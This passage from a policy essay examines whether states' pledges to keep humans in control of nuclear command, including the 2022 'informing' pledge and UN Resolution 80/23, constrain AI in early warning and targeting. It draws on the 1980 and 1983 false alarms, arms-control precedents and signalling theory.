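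The same program could also make the officer less likely to be fooled. If he can still see the satellite and radar readings separately, and checks them, he will notice when the program wrongly reports that they agree. If the program is also good at recognising harmless signals, and cuts the satellites' false reports to one crisis in 1,000, he will be fooled in only one crisis in 100,000. To get this benefit, he also needs time to check the readings and the willingness to disagree with the program.

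That willingness is uncertain. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had the final decision but deferred to the automated radar. Saltini points out that people can also trust software too little, so an officer might dismiss a correct warning. She thinks AI is most useful in narrow tasks where a second system can catch its mistakes.

Software can also limit the choices a leader considers. Kimball describes a president receiving a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms during an attack. If the menu listed three strikes and omitted waiting for more information, the president could still legally wait, but he would have to think of it himself, perhaps within minutes and while his advisers discussed the strikes.

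AI's effect on decision time is harder to predict. In the worst case Podvig describes, a Russian leader has about ten minutes between confirmation of an attack and the first impact. If AI confirmed the attack three minutes sooner, he would have thirteen. Kimball expects AI to shorten the time for human judgement because it speeds up military operations generally. Both could happen, since AI might provide earlier warning of an attack but also speed up the crisis before it. A leader might also lose the extra minutes if his commanders knew the analysis was finished and pressed him to decide sooner.

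An adversary's AI could also shorten the time a leader has to decide. If one state could continuously track another's submarines and mobile launchers, the second state might doubt that those weapons would survive an attack and feel pressure to fire first. The human-control pledges don't restrict such tracking, even though it could rush a leader more than any software in his own command post.

### What people did in June 1980 and September 1983

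On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more within seconds. Officers telephoned the North American air defence command, which received the sensor data, and learned that its sensors had detected no attack. Bomber crews had meanwhile started their engines. Three days later the false warning recurred, and crews started their engines again.

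Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee and described the cause in a report that October. The air defence command constantly sent test messages to the other headquarters to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same form as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A failed computer chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

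The officers found the error because they could ask people who had access to the original data. Petrov had less to check against in September 1983. He later said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than the five missiles his satellite system reported. He also distrusted the system because it was new. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of missile engines. Petrov reported a malfunction before ground radars could have shown whether any missiles were coming.

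The Americans checked the alarm against another source, while Petrov checked it against his knowledge of nuclear strategy, which wasn't in the satellite data. Software that combined every source into one assessment could make the American kind of check harder, because there might be nobody with separate information to call. Petrov's kind would still be possible if the assessment included enough detail for someone to see that it looked wrong.

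Better software might have prevented both alarms, so neither case proves that modern AI would be more dangerous than the machines of the 1980s. A routine error check would have caught the corrupted messages in 1980, and a program trained on satellite images might have recognised the sunlight. But both errors looked odd. The number of missiles on the American displays kept changing for no reason, and five missiles was an implausible number for a first strike. A program that had learned what an attack should look like might make much more believable mistakes.

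Nobody can measure how often it would do so in a real war. No country has launched a nuclear missile attack, so the program would have to learn from tests, simulations and peacetime launches. RSIS warns that a system that performs well in simulations may struggle in actual operations. The historical record has a similar gap, because people can study only the alarms that didn't lead to nuclear war. Another officer in Petrov's place might have reported an attack, but his superiors might then have dismissed the alarm.

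### Two readings of "informing"

The 2022 three-power paper comes closest of the joint pledges to restricting AI in nuclear warning. In it, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing" a decision on nuclear use. How much this requires them to give up depends on what they meant by "informing".

On a strict reading, the promise requires a person to control every important judgement made before information reaches the leader. Software could sort the data, but an officer would have to decide whether the signals meant an attack, using evidence he could examine himself. A program could discard a possible missile track only if a person could find out, and it could choose which strike options the president saw only if someone reviewed what it had left out. Governments would have to keep separate displays and trained staff, and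 accept some delay.

On a permissive reading, the promise requires only that a person take part. An officer who passed the program's conclusion to the president would satisfy it, even if he had no means of checking that conclusion. The promise would then rule out very little. It would bar software from sending a warning directly to the president, but none of the three governments is known to want that.

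The wording favours the strict reading. The drafters mentioned informing separately from executing, and they wrote "control and involvement", so involvement alone shouldn't be enough. But the three governments already relied on automated early warning, so they can't have meant that a person must handle every signal. The strict reading makes sense only if it applies to judgements about what the signals mean.

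Officials have not settled the question. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department urged Russia and China to follow the American example, which he called a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* describes that commitment as a promise that only humans would make decisions on deploying them, which leaves out everything before the decision. The three powers repeated the full wording at the UN on 31 October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), again without saying what "informing" covers.

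American conduct fits the permissive reading better. When the United States renewed the promise in May 2026, it announced no limits on how its nuclear command could use AI. Officers may check the software's work carefully, and classified rules may require it, but the public promise doesn't oblige them to in any way an outsider could recognise.

### Promises with a price

A government could make the strict reading explicit by promising that an officer will compare the original sensor data with the software's conclusion before any warning reaches the leader. How much the delay mattered would depend on geography. If the comparison took two minutes, an American president with more than 20 minutes between confirmation and impact would hardly notice, but a Russian leader with ten minutes would lose a fifth of his time. The delay would also begin to matter for China as it moved towards launch on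 warning, although a state prepared to wait out an attack could accept it.

Kimball proposes several firmer limits, including keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. The United States, Britain and France could probably accept this without giving up much, since their launches require a human order anyway. Russia might have more difficulty if it ever put AI into Perimeter's sensors, because those sensors help determine when launch authority passes to the bunker.

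Another of his proposals would forbid AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new ones during a war. This ban would probably rule out something commanders want. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which also recommended a human-control promise, predicted that AI would automate some of the steps between finding a target and attacking it. The commission was writing about military operations in general, and there is no public record that the United States has paid for such software for nuclear planning. On that evidence, the ban would mean giving up a future option, though it would belong in a higher grade if a classified programme exists.

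Kimball also proposes that governments report regularly to a group of experts on their use of AI in nuclear command, and in his September essay he adds independent audits. Every nuclear power would give up some secrecy by doing this, including one with no AI in its nuclear forces, because an adversary could learn something useful even from that fact. Without some disclosure, however, other states could not know whether a government had kept the stricter promises.

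### Resolution 80/23

In 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution gave the nuclear powers a chance to go a little further. Mexico drafted the text, began consultations in July and revised it in response to other governments' proposals. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

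The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states that haven't yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control and stating that systems with AI won't initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also invites these states to voluntarily tell relevant forums how they are carrying out the policies, without harming national security.

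The resolution isn't binding and sets no technical limits. Mexico's delegate stressed that it created no new mechanism and didn't affect the UN budget, according to an unofficial transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). For the United States, Britain and France, its demand for human control added little to what they had promised in 2022. The request to "operationalize" the promise was new, and would have meant explaining how it worked. China would have had to go further than in Lima, where Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

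No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The table gives their votes and their reasons. The votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) and from RSIS.

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text doesn't sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | Premature; mainly a matter for nuclear-armed states; key terms undefined |
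| Israel | Against | None in its committee speeches of 30 October and 3 November |
| North Korea | Against | None in its committee speech of 30 October |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers', according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | The subject needs more study; AI could improve nuclear command |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text overlooks other AI risks and differences between states' practices |

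In its explanation, India was the most open about what states might give up by making a wider promise. Its delegate said that humans would take decisions on nuclear use, but also that AI could have positive effects in nuclear command and that states shouldn't stigmatise a whole technology, according to the unofficial transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). India was willing to keep the decision with humans but wanted to remain free to use AI elsewhere in nuclear command.

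The reason the American, British and French governments gave suggests the same thing. The resolution mentions a benefit of AI only in verifying and supporting nuclear disarmament. If the three governments also wanted it to recognise benefits for warning and command, they were defending a capability they hoped to use. This is an inference, because they didn't specify which benefits they meant.

### Did they object to the cost or to the text?

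The votes may have had little to do with AI. The United States, Britain and France explained theirs in a statement that also rejected five other nuclear texts, mostly because of what those texts said or implied about nuclear weapons. Governments that regularly vote against disarmament resolutions might have opposed Mexico's without thinking it would require them to give anything up.

Russia's later conduct also suggests that it didn't object to the principle. It made its own statement on human involvement in its national report for the 2026 NPT Review Conference. This was part of what the Assembly had urged, although Russia affirmed the principle without explaining how it was putting it into practice. Its delegate had complained that states lacked a shared definition of "human control", and Russia avoided that problem by writing its statement alone.

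Russia is willing to use the UN for AI resolutions it drafts itself. CNews reports that in November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee adopted a Russian text on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, over Western opposition. That text expressly excludes military uses. CNews also reports that the United States firmly opposed global governance of AI at the Security Council in September. Both governments therefore had reasons unrelated to their nuclear forces to reject Mexico's resolution.

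The forum explains less about how Britain and France voted. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against that one too, but Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, even though it set up a series of talks in Geneva. Mexico's resolution created no process beyond another debate the following year, so Britain and France must have objected to something specific to the nuclear text.

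They may have objected only to Mexico's drafting. Australia, an American ally, voted in favour but told the committee that the text should have said more about the opportunities of AI. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland supported the text but thought it neglected the specific problems of human control over nuclear weapons. These were reasonable criticisms from governments with no nuclear forces to protect.

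But Mexico had already made concessions in the draft without gaining a single nuclear-armed state's vote. Egypt's delegate regretted that much of the text's ambition had been lost during the negotiations and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. He was hardly neutral, since he supported stronger disarmament measures.

The most likely explanation is that the nuclear powers could accept the principle but didn't want the Assembly to decide what it required. Four of the five recognised by the NPT had already affirmed human control when the Assembly voted, and Russia, the fifth, did so the following year. The vote is weaker evidence that any of them was protecting a specific AI system. A new draft that recognised AI's uses in warning but still asked governments to explain their human checks would be a better test. If Britain and France rejected that too, it would be hard to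 believe that the omission of AI's benefits was their real objection.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. By 27 October 2026, the First Committee had voted on a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), but it is unclear whether the committee also voted on a successor to Resolution 80/23. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that on 4 December, at a conference the nuclear powers didn't attend, 75 countries that had ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control.

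## Can a promise that costs nothing still be useful?

A promise can be useful even if it requires a government to give up nothing, mainly because it may calm a rival or make a later change of policy easier to notice. But it is weak evidence that the government would accept a limit on something it wants. Political scientists doubt such evidence because states find it easy to comply with agreements that require little of them, and because a signal that any state could send reveals little about the sender.

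### Why governments keep easy promises

Governments keep most of their international agreements, usually without any threat of punishment. By the early 1990s, a group of political scientists and lawyers had concluded that enforcement hardly mattered. They thought states mostly broke rules because the rules were unclear or because the states lacked the means to follow them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high, but they argue that this is because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

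They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who cuts the music budget, then attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that kept its budget. She hears about the same small number of wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their music, so the number of violations means little unless we know how hard the treaty was to keep.

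Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A pledge to do what a state would have done anyway has no depth by that measure.

Deeper agreements need more enforcement because each side has more to gain by cheating. In one model, two countries with 100 per cent tariffs agree to reduce them, and each punishes a violation by raising its tariffs again. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent reduction, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern should hold wherever each side would like to cheat while the other complies.

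Some famous arms agreements were shallow in this sense. In 1972 the superpowers froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Their next agreement, SALT II, required some cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members cheated. The Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 per cent over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

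There is no public evidence that the United States, Britain, France or China has broken its human-control pledge. On this theory, even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the pledges changed what they did, because none of the four seems to have wanted automatic launch. The pledges can still be useful. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements, and object only when people expect deeper ones to work as smoothly. A government that thinks a dead hand would endanger its own country isn't tempted to break its pledge, so the pledge needs no enforcement.

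However, the temptation to automate retaliation could grow if better sensors and software made it look safer, and a pledge that is easy to keep today could then become hard to keep. Downs and colleagues thought the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons were weakening for a similar reason, because the relative cost of the weapons had fallen.

### The seabed, blinding lasers and missile defence

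Three earlier rules differed in how much they required of states. The Seabed Treaty, which opened for signature in February 1971, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. Time's *Armaments Hands Beneath the Sea* ranked it well below the test ban of 1963 and the NPT of 1968.

Declassified papers show that the United States gave up little. According to a memorandum for President Johnson, enclosed with Nitze's *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)* (1968), officials preparing the American position had agreed that no weapon in the Pentagon's current or projected plans would be illegal, and that most fixed weapons on the seabed would cost more than submarines or land-based missiles. The treaty therefore ruled out only a future option, the lowest of the four grades.

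The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have restricted the United States more, because it banned all military uses of the seabed, including the fixed systems that the United States used to track submarines. Washington considered these systems essential and rejected the ban, according to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. The final treaty banned weapons that the Pentagon had not planned and allowed its tracking systems. The Lima statement similarly leaves out the warning systems that both countries are improving.

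The Seabed Treaty is stricter than any of the human-control pledges in another way. Its text, which Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs reproduces, also bans launching installations and other facilities "specifically designed" for the forbidden weapons. By contrast, a government that has promised human control may still own every part of a dead-hand system, as long as it doesn't connect them.

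The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers affected weapons that already existed. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American programmes for tactical laser weapons. The military described the weapons as tools for disrupting binoculars, gunsights and sensors, but all ten could apparently also blind people. The US government opposed a ban at the time.

One of the ten, the Laser Countermeasure System, clipped onto an M-16 rifle and needed a heavy backpack. In September, Human Rights Watch reported that the United States had approved a contract for fifty prototypes on 31 August. The Chinese arms company Norinco was also advertising a laser that could damage people's eyesight.

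Defense Secretary William Perry then prohibited the armed services from developing lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, and about a month later the Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser. The Army had already spent $23 million on it and was due to spend $17 million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. In October 1995 governments adopted the protocol, which bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

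By the report's grades, the rifle laser was at least a funded plan and close to a deployed system. The Army had sent two other laser weapons, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, although Human Rights Watch says nobody used them. But the Pentagon's spokesman said, according to the Los Angeles Times, that its civilian leaders had found the rifle laser of little value and that a soldier wearing the backpack could carry nothing else. If that was the real reason for the decision, the United States gave up a weapon that its army wanted but its political leaders did not. A government that promises to give up a system may therefore lose less than the money spent on it suggests.

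The protocol also left much of the technology unrestricted. It doesn't cover blindness caused as a side effect of legitimate military uses of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. When the ban became international law in July 1998, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) warned of an "explosion" of programmes for dazzling lasers, which could be blinding weapons under another name.

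The third rule is a 1987 American law about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's programme for shooting down Soviet missiles. The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning and it has not yet released its warheads. Because a defence would have to detect the launch and fire within those minutes, it was an obvious candidate for automation. Congress forbade federal agencies to plan, fund or support any command system that would let such a defence fire without an affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority. The law also covered the phase just after boost, when a missile releases its warheads.

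It is hard to say how much this rule would have weakened the defence. It applied to a funded plan, since engineers were designing the first phase of the system and the same act set the programme's budget for 1988. But the United States never deployed a boost-phase defence of this kind, so nobody found out how many missiles would have got through while a person decided. As with Perimeter's switch, the wording also leaves it unclear whether an officer had to approve each shot or only switch the system on when an attack seemed likely.

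Unlike the pledges, the law applied to planning and spending, so members of Congress with access to secret budgets could have caught a violation years before the system was ready. A government that has promised only to keep humans in control of nuclear use doesn't clearly break its word until it launches, when it is too late to object.

### How much can a rival learn from the pledges?

The second reason for doubt is that a government that secretly wants a dead hand can promise human control as easily as one that doesn't, so the promise doesn't reveal which kind of government made it. To be informative, a signal must be more costly for a government that doesn't mean it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands, so that people at home will punish them if they don't follow through, or they can sink costs by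 spending money at the start, as when they mobilise troops.

Making the human-control pledges took little more than diplomats' time. The pledges constrain leaders slightly, most of all in the United States, where Congress has put a version of the principle into law. But voters and legislators can punish only a breach they know about, and a government would keep a crewless trigger secret. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) describes commitment and costly signalling as two major ways international institutions might influence states. The pledges have no institution behind them that could provide either.

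Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government secretly wants a dead hand. If every government would make the pledge, whether or not it wanted a dead hand, the pledge leaves that estimate at 20 per cent. Suppose instead that half of the governments that want a dead hand would refuse, perhaps because they fear exposure, while every other government would agree. The pledge then lowers the estimate to 11 per cent.

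Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that "cheap talk" between adversaries can change what they believe about each other's intentions, even though the words themselves carry no penalty. In his model, a threatened state may stand firm or back down, but it may also build up its arms, find allies or strike first. These last three responses can hurt the state that made the threat, so its leader has reason not to make one lightly.

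This argument fits threats better than reassurances, because almost every government would like its rivals to relax. But a promise of human control does have a small disadvantage of this sort, since it makes a nuclear threat less frightening. Russia weakened its threats a little in this way in 2026 when it said that human judgement was decisive, which makes its statement slightly more informative. But the wording is vague enough to preserve most of the fear that Medvedev's talk of a "Dead Hand" relied on.

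### What a free promise might still achieve

Richard Nixon argued for promising early when he said in March 1969 that a seabed agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start" (quoted by FAS). Once a weapon has a budget, some companies and officers have an interest in defending it. The Army, for example, was still awarding contracts for its rifle laser two months before the Pentagon cancelled the weapon. A promise of human control might rule out automatic retaliation while nobody has an interest in defending it.

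The best evidence for this would be a document in which an official rejected a crewless design because of the pledge. No such document is public, but it would probably be secret if it existed. The lack of nuclear weapons on the seabed is also weak evidence, since the Pentagon had no plans to put them there.

A promise may also constrain a leader by making a later reversal more visible. Because the original draft was on record, Kimball could point out that the State Department had dropped the nuclear clause from its 2023 declaration. Showing that this visibility matters would require a case where a government faced consequences for weakening its wording, for example in Congress or in its relations with allies. Washington doesn't seem to have faced any. Only changes in wording are visible this way, however. If engineers in a bunker connected the sensors to the rockets, the published promise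 would stay the same.

Reassurance could be valuable because a government that believes its rival keeps humans in control has less reason to automate its own forces out of fear. Saltini warns that governments could misunderstand each other's intentions, with grave consequences, and that one state's adoption of AI might push others to match it or change their military doctrines. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the five NPT nuclear powers discuss what assurances they could give each other about AI in their nuclear systems.

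This argument works only if the rival believes the promise. There is no good public evidence of that belief, such as an intelligence assessment in which analysts were less alarmed after Lima, or a plan for automation that a government dropped because its rival had promised not to automate. Saltini also notes that there is no simple way to verify that humans have the final say. The seabed was easier to monitor. American officials argued that any structure capable of handling nuclear devices there would be large and hard to conceal, and that nobody would break the treaty to install just one or two weapons. A dead hand might need only a cable or some new software, in a building that foreigners can't enter. A false promise could even do harm if a rival believed it and ignored signs of a crewless system.

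The last argument is that an easy agreement can lead to talks on a harder one. The Future of Life Institute sees a joint declaration by the five powers as a first step towards common testing standards, regular meetings and each government inspecting its own systems. Its proposal grew out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of discussions among experts from the five countries between 2022 and 2024. The final meeting was in Geneva, less than three weeks after the Lima statement. So people from all five countries were willing to discuss the subject, but they were not negotiating for their governments.

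The history of arms control gives this argument mixed support. In the Seabed Treaty, governments promised to keep working on further measures against an arms race on the ocean floor. They held review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 but never agreed on a wider ban, so this promise also turned out to require little of them. Nuclear arms control went better. After the shallow agreements of the 1970s, the superpowers agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles and then to cut the warheads covered by the START treaty by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues are unsure how deep those later treaties were, because the Soviet political system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. The order of events also doesn't prove that the earlier agreements made the later ones possible.

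An easy promise can also substitute for a harder one. In 2025 the United States, Britain and France repeated their promise of human control while voting against Resolution 80/23, which asked them to put it into practice openly. The strongest evidence that the pledges lead to harder limits would be governments using them as the starting point for negotiating rules on warning systems or target selection.

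### Why refuse something that is free?

It seems suspicious when a government withholds a promise that would cost it nothing, as China did until Lima and Russia did until 2026. The promise may have a hidden cost, such as restricting a programme. Or the government may be bargaining, because a promise that costs it nothing may still be valuable to the other side, which might offer something in return.

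In the earlier example, half of the governments that wanted a dead hand refused to make the pledge and all the others agreed, so a refusal proved that a government wanted one. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the governments that don't want a dead hand also refuse, because they distrust the sponsor or dislike the wording. A refusal then raises the rival's estimate of the chance that a government wants a dead hand from 20 per cent to only 29 per cent. The more likely governments are to refuse for harmless reasons, the less suspicion a refusal deserves.

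The American military's reaction to the seabed proposal shows that a promise can meet many objections even when it affects no planned weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1968 of "a potential for grave harm", although officials had agreed that no planned American weapon was at stake. The memorandum that Nitze sent with his letter lists the Pentagon's doubts. Words such as "emplaced" had no precise meaning, so the treaty might accidentally ban something useful. Its language could set legal precedents, an adversary might use the treaty as cover for espionage, and the forbidden weapons might turn out to be useful one day. Russia made a similar objection in 2025, when it complained that key terms in Resolution 80/23 had no agreed definition.

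The Chiefs' staff soon expected to lose the argument and prepared to ask for narrower terms. In April 1969, *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* described these terms to Henry Kissinger. The military wanted the ban to cover only fixed weapons, begin 3 miles from the coast instead of 12, and include no formal right of inspection. Keeny and Halperin, who were on the National Security Council staff, thought none of the disputed points was of overriding importance. If the United States opened with a ban on fixed weapons only, they expected it to end up also banning systems that move along the seabed, in return for the Soviet Union dropping its proposed ban on other military activities. The narrower opening would therefore have held back a concession that they expected the United States to make anyway.

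One of the objections did concern a real disadvantage. The military didn't want Soviet inspectors to examine American seabed installations, which had nothing to do with the weapons the treaty would ban. A government with no wish to automate its nuclear forces might likewise refuse to promise human control if it expected the promise to lead to demands for access to its command bunkers.

One obstacle to an agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute, is that each of the five governments is unclear about how it might integrate AI into nuclear command. An undecided government can also refuse an agreement in order to keep its options open, even if it isn't hiding a programme or waiting for a better offer.

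Whether a government later changes its position can help distinguish these explanations. If it accepts the same words after receiving something in return, or after helping to write the text, its refusal was probably about bargaining or politics. If it rejects a particular phrase in every forum and leaves it out of texts it drafts itself, accepting the phrase would probably mean giving something up. China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons once it could agree on the sentence with Washington alone, which suggests that its earlier refusal was political. What it received in return, if anything, is not public.

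Neither China nor Russia has adopted the wider wording on "informing" and "executing", which might restrict systems that both countries have. But governments have offered it to them mostly in texts that originated in the West, which makes the refusals harder to interpret. They are weak evidence that a promise about the decision has a hidden drawback, and somewhat better evidence that a promise about warning and launch systems does.

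### From nuclear pledges to limits on military AI

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to treating the pledges as proof that rival states will accept limits on AI. Its February 2025 policy brief based its case for a five-power declaration on statements that all five had supposedly made. But Saltini wrote in the same month that Russia had made no similar statement, although Russian experts agreed that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The proposed declaration would also cover systems that support this decision, where governments want to use AI. Promises about the decision itself don't show that governments would accept limits on those systems.

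The institute is more cautious elsewhere in the brief. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, writes that most leaders and experts agree on keeping AI away from the nuclear button, but he leaves open what part AI should play in gathering information for leaders. The brief also lists fear of losing a strategic edge as an obstacle. That fear applies to faster intelligence analysis or better targeting, which could give one side an advantage, but hardly to a crewless launch system that nobody wants.

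Kimball accepts that a consensus on human control exists, but considers it insufficient. He also writes that the major military powers have generally resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and that the United States has favoured voluntary guidelines while trying to adopt such weapons faster. This behaviour is better evidence about limits on military AI than their nuclear pledges are, because limits on autonomous weapons would require these governments to give up something they want.

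The pledges show that rivals can agree on a sentence about human control even when relations are bad, and that no NPT nuclear power now wants to argue publicly for letting machines decide on nuclear war. A government that later changed its position would have to contradict its own pledge, which might help officials who opposed the change. The pledges can't show that a government would cancel a system it was building, or keep its word if it suspected a rival of cheating.

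A general limit on autonomous weapons would probably be more like the tariff agreement that Downs and colleagues describe. If one army let drones choose their own targets and the other didn't, the first might gain an advantage, so each would be tempted to cheat and would want a way to punish the other for cheating. The most convincing evidence that states can accept such a limit would be a government cancelling a funded AI weapon because of an agreement and letting others check. The laser protocol is the closest of the three older cases, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders considered the rifle attachment it gave up nearly useless, and three years later the Pentagon was still developing lasers that could dazzle people.
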